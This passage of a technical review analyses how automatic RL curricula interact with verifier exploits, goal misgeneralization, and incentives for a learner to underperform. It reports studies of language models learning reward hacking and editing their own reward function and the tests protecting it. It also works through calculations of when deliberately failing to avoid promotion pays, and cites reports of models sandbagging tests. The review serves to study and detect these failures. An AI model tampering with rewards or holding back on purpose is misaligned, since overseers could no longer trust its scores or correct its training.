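Another option is to audit a sample of the accepted answers with a more reliable method, such as human review. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one exploit, an auditor who recognises every exploit must check about 180 answers if 1.6% of them are exploits, but only eight if a third are. Audits are therefore most informative on the hardest tasks in use.

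The controller can use the audit to estimate the honest success rate. If the measured success rate is 50% and 60% of the audited successes are exploits, the honest success rate is 20%, so the controller should make the tasks easier. This stops exploits from driving the difficulty ever higher, but the training algorithm still rewards them.

Moya and colleagues used audits to find exploits during training, then pushed the model's weights away from them in a direction chosen to keep the acceptance rate rising at the same pace. They tested this on a small model that had to replace digits in a sequence, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. The initial training examples included as many exploits as correct answers. With ordinary GRPO, the verifier ended up accepting 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers raised the share of correct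 answers to 95.2%, and auditing all of them raised it only to 97.2%. This is a large effect, but the task was tiny, the audits were error-free and the exploit was the same on every problem. Varied exploits would probably require more audits.

Stricter checks reduce the number of exploits that succeed. Thaman protected the scoring files, limited which other files the models could read and checked each step of the work. This reduced the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed (83.2% before, 82.8% after). The same proportional reduction in the programming example would lower the exploit rate from 1% to about 0.12%. Exploits would then make up a third of successes only when honest success fell to about 0.25%, so tasks could get harder before the same problem appeared. However, Thaman's figures come from finished models, and a model in training could discover exploits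 that the new checks miss.

A strict check may be too weak if it runs only occasionally. In the arithmetic experiments that Gupta and Joshi describe, using a fully reliable verifier at every tenth step only delayed the harm from milder flaws. Preventing a complete collapse required using it at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the answers that triggered the flaw. Stricter checks can also reject honest work. In another study in the review, 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote to repair a faulty verifier were defective and rejected the reference solution.

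A designer can also reduce how often the model exploits before reinforcement learning begins. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the exploits from the example solutions, the model most prone to exploiting almost never did so during later training. It solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, more than with any other remedy they tried.

Finally, the designer can set a ceiling on difficulty. To keep exploits below 10% of successes, the honest success rate must be more than nine times the exploit rate. That means above 9% if 1% of attempts succeed through exploits, and above 45% if 5% do. The ceiling must therefore fall as exploits spread, which requires audits or another measure of honest success. A fixed ceiling would stop difficulty from rising indefinitely, but an exploit that always worked could still spread. The measured success rate would then rise above the controller's target. Because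 the same would happen if the learner had honestly mastered the hardest tasks allowed, the designer would need an audit to decide whether to raise or lower the ceiling.

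## How the mix and order of tasks shape the goal an agent learns

A learner can pick up the wrong goal even when the verifier makes no mistakes. Suppose a simulated mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, and every practice maze has the cheese in the top-left corner. Going to the corner and going to the cheese then earn the same reward. The difference shows only when the cheese is moved and the mouse, which can still find its way through a maze, runs to the empty corner. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, where "goal" means only what the learner's behaviour reliably brings about. Auditing the accepted attempts wouldn't help, because the mouse did reach the cheese in every one. The goal it learns depends on how often it practises on tasks where the two goals lead to different rewards, which is set by the curriculum.

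The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent trained on levels where a coin was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) was the first academic work to focus on such failures, and its experiments suggest that more varied training can reduce them.

Making tasks easier can remove situations that an agent needs to learn the intended goal. In an experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent earned rewards for apples and could pick up shields, which earned no reward but protected it from monsters. An agent trained on short episodes always had monsters around, and it still preferred shields to apples after the monsters had gone. An agent trained on longer episodes encountered situations without monsters and behaved as intended. A curriculum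 that starts with short episodes could create the same problem, at least until the episodes grow longer.

### How rare the separating mazes can be

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured how many practice levels must separate the intended goal from the wrong one. They built three kinds of maze on a 13-by-13 grid:

- In the first, the cheese is usually in the corner. Separating mazes put it anywhere.
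- In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish. Separating mazes put the two in different places, and reaching the dish ends the attempt.
- In the third, the mouse earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Practice mazes usually have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is sensible. Separating mazes have 10 keys and 3 chests, so it wastes time.

Their first theorem shows why a few separating mazes may not be enough. Let returns lie between 0 and 1, and let α be the share of separating mazes in training. A mouse that always heads for the corner loses nothing on the other mazes, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. Training never reaches the exact optimum, so suppose it can stop anywhere within 0.02 of the best return. If α is 0.01, the corner-seeking mouse then counts as fully trained. If 90% of the mazes it later meets are separating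 ones, and heading for the corner lowers its return by more than 0.8 on each, its average return will be more than 0.72 below the best possible.

The theorem shows that training could end with such a policy, but whether it does also depends on which goal is easier for the network to learn. In the dish mazes, the researchers repeated the dish's position six times in the mouse's input to make the dish more prominent. When they included it only once, even random practice worked fairly well with few separating mazes.

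The second theorem concerns minimax regret. If the learner's largest regret on any mix of levels is within ε of the smallest possible, its average return is within ε of the best on every mix, including the one it meets after training. A policy that sees the whole maze can in principle behave perfectly in every maze, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. The learner's regret on the worst mix is therefore at most ε, and its regret on any other mix can't be higher.

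This guarantee has demanding assumptions. The setter must find the worst mix, though falling slightly short weakens the guarantee only slightly. The levels it can set must include separating levels, and the reward must be right on them. The researchers acknowledge that designers may well get the reward wrong in such rare cases. An exploit would then make matters worse, because it raises the best return available on a level, which gives a learner that doesn't use it high regret there. The guarantee also weakens if the learner can't see everything relevant, because some regret may then be unavoidable, as in the T-shaped mazes of Beukman and colleagues.

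### What happened in the mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared random practice with robust PLR and ACCEL, the two methods described earlier that save levels with high estimated regret. They varied the share of separating mazes from one in 100,000 to one in ten, with runs at zero and 100% for comparison. They then tested the mice on newly generated separating mazes.

With random practice, the mouse pursued the wrong goal unless separating mazes made up about 10% of the total in the corner and key tasks, or about 1% in the dish task. In the earlier coin experiments, moving the coin in 2% of levels had been enough. The mice that pursued the wrong goal still did well on ordinary mazes and were good at reaching the corner or the dish, so they hadn't simply failed to learn.

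In the corner task, every regret-based method worked when 1% of mazes were separating ones, and some worked with fewer. ACCEL did best when it used exact regret, which the researchers calculated by solving each maze with a separate program. With exact regret, it worked in all three tasks at every nonzero share of separating mazes. The training settings imply that a run on the corner task generates roughly 1.6 million new mazes, of which about 16 are separating ones at the lowest nonzero share. The mouse could learn from so few because ACCEL made edited copies of mazes.

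The regret-based runs took about twice as long as random ones because they also had to test mazes. But in the dish task, when separating mazes were very rare, random practice didn't match most regret-based methods even with seven and a half times as much of it.

The regret-based methods also failed in some cases. Robust PLR can only save mazes that the generator has produced, so it had no separating mazes to train on when the generator produced none. ACCEL had the same problem in the main experiments, where its edits could change the walls but not move the cheese away from the corner. When the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese, ACCEL succeeded even with no separating mazes in the original mix. Some mice that did well overall still failed when the cheese was in particular places.

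The worst failure came in the key task when ACCEL had to estimate regret, which it did by subtracting the current average return on a maze from the best return so far. With only three chests, the mouse rarely got a high return by chance, so the best return so far was too low and the separating mazes seemed to have little regret. ACCEL then did worse than random practice. Using exact regret avoided this, but calculating it meant checking 21,600 orders of collecting keys and chests in every maze, which would be impractical for most real tasks.

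Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried setters that minimised the mouse's return. In most runs of the corner task, about 80% of the mazes these setters saved were unsolvable. The mice in this task did badly even on ordinary mazes.

### Would a 50% success rate find them?

A mouse that always goes to the corner has zero regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it isn't. A setter that chooses mazes with high regret therefore keeps choosing separating mazes, where the cheese is elsewhere, until the mouse changes its behaviour. A curriculum that targets a 50% success rate may not choose these mazes. The table compares exact regret with p(1 − p), where p is the success rate and every success earns a reward of 1.

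| Maze | Success rate | Regret | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner, route mastered | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheese in the corner, difficult route | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Cheese elsewhere, sometimes found by chance | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Cheese elsewhere, never found | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The mouse fails every attempt at the maze that most clearly reveals the wrong goal. That maze gets the highest regret, but its p(1 − p) is zero, the same as for a maze the mouse has mastered, and *DAPO*'s filter would discard it. A difficulty controller could hold the success rate at 50% for a whole run by making the route to the corner longer, without ever moving the cheese.

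A 50% rule could still help if the mouse sometimes comes across the cheese by chance, for example when the cheese lies near the route to the corner. Practice on those mazes might weaken the habit enough for the mouse to start succeeding on others. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that nobody has studied learnability-based curricula in this setting, and that such curricula may help to the extent that they favour separating levels.

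The size of the effect would depend on the settings. If 1% of levels are separating levels, the 5,000 random levels that SFL tests by default include about 50 of them. Even if all 50 are among the 1,000 levels it saves, they make up only 5% of the saved levels and about 3% of practice, because half of practice is still random. Random practice in the corner task needed about 10% separating levels.

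Choosing the right maze won't help unless the mouse can also learn from failing it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used PPO, which compares each result with a critic's prediction. A critic trained mostly on corner mazes would at first predict a reward for heading to the corner, so failing there would discourage the mouse from doing it again. GRPO compares results within a group, so a group of identical failures would teach the mouse nothing.

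### A series of increasingly gameable tasks

A curriculum also determines what the learner practises first. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and others tested whether a language model that learns mild forms of reward hacking goes on to more serious ones. The rewards in this study were faulty, unlike those in the mazes. The researchers trained the model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, then tested it on one where it could edit its own reward function. It sometimes edited the function, although it had never practised that task.

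McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, repeated the experiment with a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, and slightly different tasks:

1. The model answers a philosophical question and earns a reward for agreeing with the user.
2. It rates the user's bad poems and earns a reward for a generous score.
3. It checks a list of safety steps and earns a reward for reporting that they are all complete, when some aren't.
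4. It does the same with a differently presented list.
5. It has to look up a number that isn't in any file, in a folder that contains a mock copy of its reward function and a test meant to detect changes to it.

The model trained on its own successful attempts at each of the first four tasks in turn. The fifth task was only a test, which the model could pass by changing both the reward function and the code meant to protect that function.

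With this standard training, the model never altered its reward. But two of the three runs stopped before training on the third task, because the model had produced fewer than ten successful examples of it. Only one run completed the series, so the result is weak evidence that smaller models don't learn to alter their reward.

In another version, the model could see its reward after a failed attempt, reflect on how to do better and try again, up to five times. It then trained on the successful attempts. This produced very rare cases of reward tampering in two of three runs, even though the final test allowed no reflection. Without any training, GPT-4o-mini never cheated on the fourth task in 10,000 separate attempts, but it did so in 2% of trials when it could reflect and retry. The most prone of the larger models cheated in 97% of such trials. A model can therefore discover some of these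 strategies without working through the series, although no model altered its reward without training.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, treats the original series as direct evidence that faulty rewards can teach a reusable habit of exploiting them. That reading is fair, but it doesn't address whether the order of the tasks matters. McKee-Reid and colleagues always used the same order, so their runs can't separate the effect of the order from the effect of practising on gameable tasks at all.

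People also built these series by hand, choosing tasks where only gaming earned a high reward and ordering them from mild gaming to serious. McKee-Reid and colleagues point out that in ordinary training, gaming would probably account for only a small fraction of the successful examples. No automatic curriculum chose the tasks, so the experiments don't show how likely one is to produce such a sequence. But it wouldn't need to recognise gaming to do so. The later tasks were also harder to game, so sorting the same tasks by success rate might put them in much the same order.

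### Testing the effect of order

Deng and colleagues' programming experiments showed that reordering the same problems can change when exploits take over. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tested whether order also affects the goals agents learn from correct rewards. The agents had to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Twelve agents trained on one object each, and 96 trained on one object and then another. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

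Agents often kept their goals from the first stage after the second, even when the second object shared no features with the first. When the two objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature. Reversing the order could then considerably change the agent's final preferences.

Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. In a version where all features are equally easy to learn, training on an object with two features adds

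(T − v)/2

to the value of each, where v is the object's current value and T is the value at which training has no further effect. Let T be 1 and let every feature start at 0. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 0.5 each. A red diamond is then already worth 0.5, so training on it adds only 0.25 to red and 0.25 to diamond. The agent ends up valuing crosses at 0.5 and diamonds at 0.25, and would prefer a black cross to a black diamond although it practised on diamonds last. With the stages reversed, it would prefer the diamond.

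Across all the agents, however, order explained only a small part of the variation in preferences, and a version of the model that ignored order predicted those preferences almost as well as the full one. The features the agents trained on mattered more, and shape generally had a stronger influence than colour. Each agent had only one training run. The researchers also fixed the stages in advance, so an agent's results never affected what it practised next.

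Under the same model, the order of the cheese mazes could affect what the mouse learns to seek, though nobody has tested this prediction. If "cheese" and "corner" are two features and the mouse first practises with the cheese in the corner, each feature gets a value of 0.5. Later practice with the cheese elsewhere raises the value of cheese to 1 but leaves corner at 0.5, so the mouse is still somewhat attracted to the corner. If the mouse instead starts with the cheese elsewhere, cheese reaches 1 first, and the corner mazes then add nothing to the value of corner. A curriculum that starts with the easiest mazes would tend to put the corner mazes first, which is the worse order, if cheese is easier to find when it is always in the same place.

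## Whether a learner can gain by keeping tasks easy

An automatic curriculum makes tasks harder when the learner succeeds, so a success now can mean less reward later. A learner that took this into account might earn more reward by failing on purpose. Economists know this problem from factories and sales teams, where good results lead to higher targets. In reinforcement learning, it arises only if training credits an attempt with its effect on later attempts, which ordinary training usually doesn't do.

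### The ratchet effect

Economic planners often base a factory's next target partly on its current output. As Weitzman (1980) explained in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, the factory then has to weigh the reward for producing more now against higher targets later. Economists call the resulting cut in output the ratchet effect.

*Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) analyses a two-period version. The planner sees how much a firm produces but not how productive it is. To keep an unproductive firm in business, the planner has to cover its high costs, and a productive firm makes a profit on the same terms. Once the planner learns that a firm is productive, it can offer less generous terms.

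Suppose a productive firm can make a profit of 5 in the first year by producing freely, but then makes nothing in the second year because the planner knows its costs. If it poses as an unproductive firm by producing as little as one, it makes 3 each year, or 6 in total. Producing freely is better only if the firm values second-year profit at less than two thirds of first-year profit.

The planner could remove the problem by promising not to revise the terms, but Freixas and colleagues assume it can't make that promise binding. They found that the planner may then pay more per unit in the first year than would be best if there were no second year, so that productive firms reveal how productive they are. A curriculum is closer to Weitzman's model, in which a known rule sets future targets, because the designer usually programs the rule before training starts.

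People don't always respond to rising targets by holding back. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2010) found substantial ratchet effects in laboratory experiments, but they nearly disappeared when the researchers introduced labour market competition. *The Ratchet Effect* used nine annual surveys of senior managers and found that good results led to higher targets. However, the managers then perceived their next target as easier, so the researchers rejected the idea that rising targets had weakened their incentives.

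### Staying at 79%

Suppose a learner can succeed on 95% of attempts at its current level, and each success earns a reward of 1. The controller checks the success rate after every 200 attempts and promotes the learner if the rate is at least 80%. After that, the controller adjusts the difficulty to hold the success rate at 50%.

If the learner does its best, it earns an average of 0.95 per attempt until the first check and 0.5 after it. If it deliberately fails often enough to keep its success rate at 79%, it earns an average of 0.79 per attempt throughout training. Over 10,000 attempts, doing its best earns 5,090 and holding back earns 7,900. By holding back, the learner gives up 32 successes before the first check, but it makes up for them within about 110 attempts afterwards.

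The result depends on how much later rewards count. If each attempt counts γ times as much as the one before it, and the controller checks after n attempts, holding back is better when

γⁿ > (0.95 − 0.79)/(0.95 − 0.5) ≈ 0.36.

The learner can gain by holding back only if the discount factor γ is above about 0.995 when the check comes after 200 attempts, or above 0.95 when it comes after 20. If γ is zero, only the current attempt counts, so the learner never gains by holding back.

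Staying just below the threshold is also difficult. A learner whose true success rate is 79% has about a 40% chance of reaching 160 successes in 200 attempts, so it would soon be promoted by luck. To avoid this, it would need to count its successes and start failing deliberately after 159, or keep its success rate lower. At a true rate of 70%, the chance of promotion is about one in a thousand per check, and the learner still earns more than 0.5 per attempt.

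The calculation changes if there is a hardest level. Suppose a learner that accepts promotion spends 10,000 attempts at 50%, then masters the hardest level and succeeds 95% of the time. After the first 10,000 attempts, it has 2,900 fewer successes than a learner that stays at 79%. It then gains an average of 0.16 successes per attempt on the other learner and overtakes it after about 18,000 more attempts.

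Some controllers offer nothing to gain. Take the staircase rule, which raises the difficulty by u after each success and lowers it by d after each failure. If N attempts include S successes and change the difficulty by C in total, then

S/N = d/(u + d) + C/(N(u + d)).

The first term is the rule's resting rate, and the learner can exceed it only by making the difficulty rise. Deliberate failures lower the difficulty, but the successes lost this way exactly equal the extra successes gained on the easier tasks. At the lowest difficulty, deliberate failures gain nothing. The incentive in the 79% example therefore comes from the promotion threshold, which lets the learner succeed far more than half the time without a change in difficulty.

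A learner could exploit a success threshold set at a percentile of its recent scores in a different way. If it gives enough weight to future rewards, it could score badly until the threshold falls, then improve so slowly that almost every attempt beats its recent scores.

### Why ordinary training favours success now

A training algorithm doesn't necessarily train a learner to pursue every available reward. GRPO compares answers to the same question and uses only the rewards those answers earned. Suppose a model fails on purpose often enough to keep its success rate at 79%. In a large group, each success gets an advantage of about +0.5 and each failure about −1.9, so the update makes deliberate failures less likely. The model's success rate then rises towards 95%, and the controller promotes it to harder tasks.

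If the model's failures keep the next day's questions easy, the next day's rewards will be higher, but the earlier failures get no credit for this. GRPO uses those rewards to compare the next day's answers with one another, and subtracting the group average removes the benefit they all share.

The rats that Galbicka and colleagues trained with a percentile schedule also mostly did what earned an immediate reward, even though longer runs of presses brought them no more food per trial.

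Reinforcement learning credits later rewards within an attempt. *MONA* (2025) describes the usual aim as maximising the expected sum of current and future rewards, with later rewards discounted. For a robot, that sum normally ends with the attempt, while most curricula change the difficulty between attempts. If the difficulty changed within an attempt, the learner could have an incentive to keep tasks easy. For example, a language model might work through 50 problems in one session and be trained on its total score. If each correct answer made the next problem harder, a few early mistakes could raise the total, and training would reinforce them.

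*MONA* proposes crediting each step only with its own immediate reward. That reward includes an overseer's judgment of how promising the step is, so that the learner can still make useful long-term plans. In the session of 50 problems, training would then not credit an early mistake with any reward from the easier problems that followed.

It isn't always obvious how far credit extends. *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives the example of a language model trained to predict the next word or word-piece. Training also encourages the network to do calculations that help with later predictions, even though each prediction could be considered a separate episode. The report also warns that an outer loop of selection can create incentives that reach across episodes.

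### Selection among whole training runs

Population-based training, one such outer loop, trains several learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst with copies of the best, usually with small changes to the copies' training settings. If "best" means the highest recent reward, and each learner has its own curriculum, a learner that stays at a 79% success rate on easier tasks beats one that has been promoted to harder tasks and succeeds half the time. The first learner's weights and settings then spread through the population, even though no update within any run reinforced failing.

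A learner that is stuck at 79%, without failing on purpose, would also replace better learners that had moved on to harder tasks. If the outer loop can change how the curriculum picks tasks, it may also favour settings that pick easy ones.

The remedy is to compare all the learners on the same tasks. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) did this with populations of eight language models. Their outer loop could change many training settings, including how tasks were sampled, but it ranked the models by their scores on separate validation tasks. A model that kept its training tasks easy would gain nothing directly and would probably score worse, because it would have learned less. The method outperformed independent runs with the same total computation on four benchmarks, but the researchers didn't test whether any model held back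 to keep its tasks easy.

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), an earlier project with automatically generated games, also held out validation tasks. It divided each score by an estimate of the best score achievable on that task and compared agents only on the lower half of their results, so an agent couldn't rank well just by scoring high on a few easy games.

### A test for hidden incentives

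Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested which kinds of training make a learner give up reward now to get easier conditions later. They used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous action. In the standard game, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

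| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. In a curriculum, cooperating is like failing on purpose to make the next task easier. Cooperating increases the total discounted reward only if the next reward counts more than half as much as the current one. The researchers set the discount factor γ to zero, so the learner was supposed to defect, and they counted frequent cooperation as failing the test.

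| Training set-up | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary updates from the current reward | Almost always defected |
| Population-based training | Often cooperated, especially with large populations and frequent selection |
| Outer loop that maximised total reward over several steps | Cooperated |
| The same outer loop, looking at one step only | Did not learn to cooperate |
| Q-learning, with no outer loop | Mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs |

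Population-based training produced cooperation even when it selected learners after every step, using only their latest reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest this happened because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it tends to have a higher reward than one that has been defecting.

They think the same correlation explains the Q-learning result. Q-learning keeps an average reward for each action and usually picks the action with the higher average. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But the learner tends to repeat its last action, so it mostly cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defects after defecting, for −0.5. The two averages can then stay close. The learner always defected unless it began in a particular state and with an artificial first memory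 of a bad result from defecting.

A curriculum could produce a similar correlation, because a learner that often fails gets easier tasks. An algorithm that compares attempts at tasks of different difficulty might then credit the learner's habits for rewards it earned because the tasks were easy. GRPO avoids this mistake by comparing answers to the same question.

In a second test, the learner had to predict two random numbers that averaged zero. Predicting above 0.5 for one of them made the other perfectly predictable on the next step. Learners given ordinary training again did not exploit this, while those given population-based training often did.

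The researchers' remedy, context swapping, moves the learners between copies of the environment at every step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to whichever learner arrives next, so a learner that cooperates no longer looks better than its peers. In most cases, this reduced cooperation to near the level of ordinary training. With only ten learners and selection after every step, they still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping also prevented Q-learning from settling on cooperation.

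Swapping didn't work in a more complicated simulation, in which a program recommended news articles and the recommendations changed readers' interests. Population-based training made the program more accurate but also made the readers change faster, and swapping didn't significantly slow that change. Krueger and colleagues think swapping doesn't suit this simulation because the groups of readers become less alike over time, so the best recommendations for one group may be wrong for another. Learners with separate curricula could have the same problem, since one may be working on much harder tasks than another.

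A designer could instead set one difficulty for a group of learners based on their average results. If nine of ten learners succeed 95% of the time and one holds back to 79%, the average is still 93%, and the controller moves them all to harder tasks. IESE (2015), a business school, describes a similar finding from a company with hundreds of branches, where targets worked best when they were based partly on the results of employees in similar roles. But a shared difficulty doesn't help if all the learners hold back.

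### What has been observed

The 79% calculation shows that some curricula would reward holding back, and Krueger and colleagues' experiments show that some kinds of training can respond to such an incentive. There appears to be no published case of a learner holding back under a real automatic curriculum, and no experiment that repeats their test with one. Their environments were deliberately simple, so that a learner exposed to the incentive would probably act on it. In the dilemma, the learner's policy is a single number and the benefit arrives on the next step, whereas under a curriculum the benefit might come hundreds of attempts later and depend on many other results.

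A model that reasons about its own training could in principle hold back without an outer loop. It would have to know or guess the promotion rule, and have some reason to prefer easier tasks or higher future rewards. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) reports that language models have deliberately scored below their ability in tests. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that this can be the best plan when enough later reward depends on staying below a threshold. Neither result comes from a training curriculum. In a curriculum, training updates would also discourage deliberate failure on any question that the model sometimes answers correctly.

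When a learner stays just below a promotion threshold, its success rate alone doesn't show whether it is holding back. A designer can check by mixing in tasks of the same difficulty whose results the controller ignores. If the learner succeeded on 95 of 100 ignored tasks but 79 of 100 that counted, the gap would be more than three times its standard error. Equal rates would be harder to interpret, because the learner might have reached its limit or might be holding back on both kinds of task.
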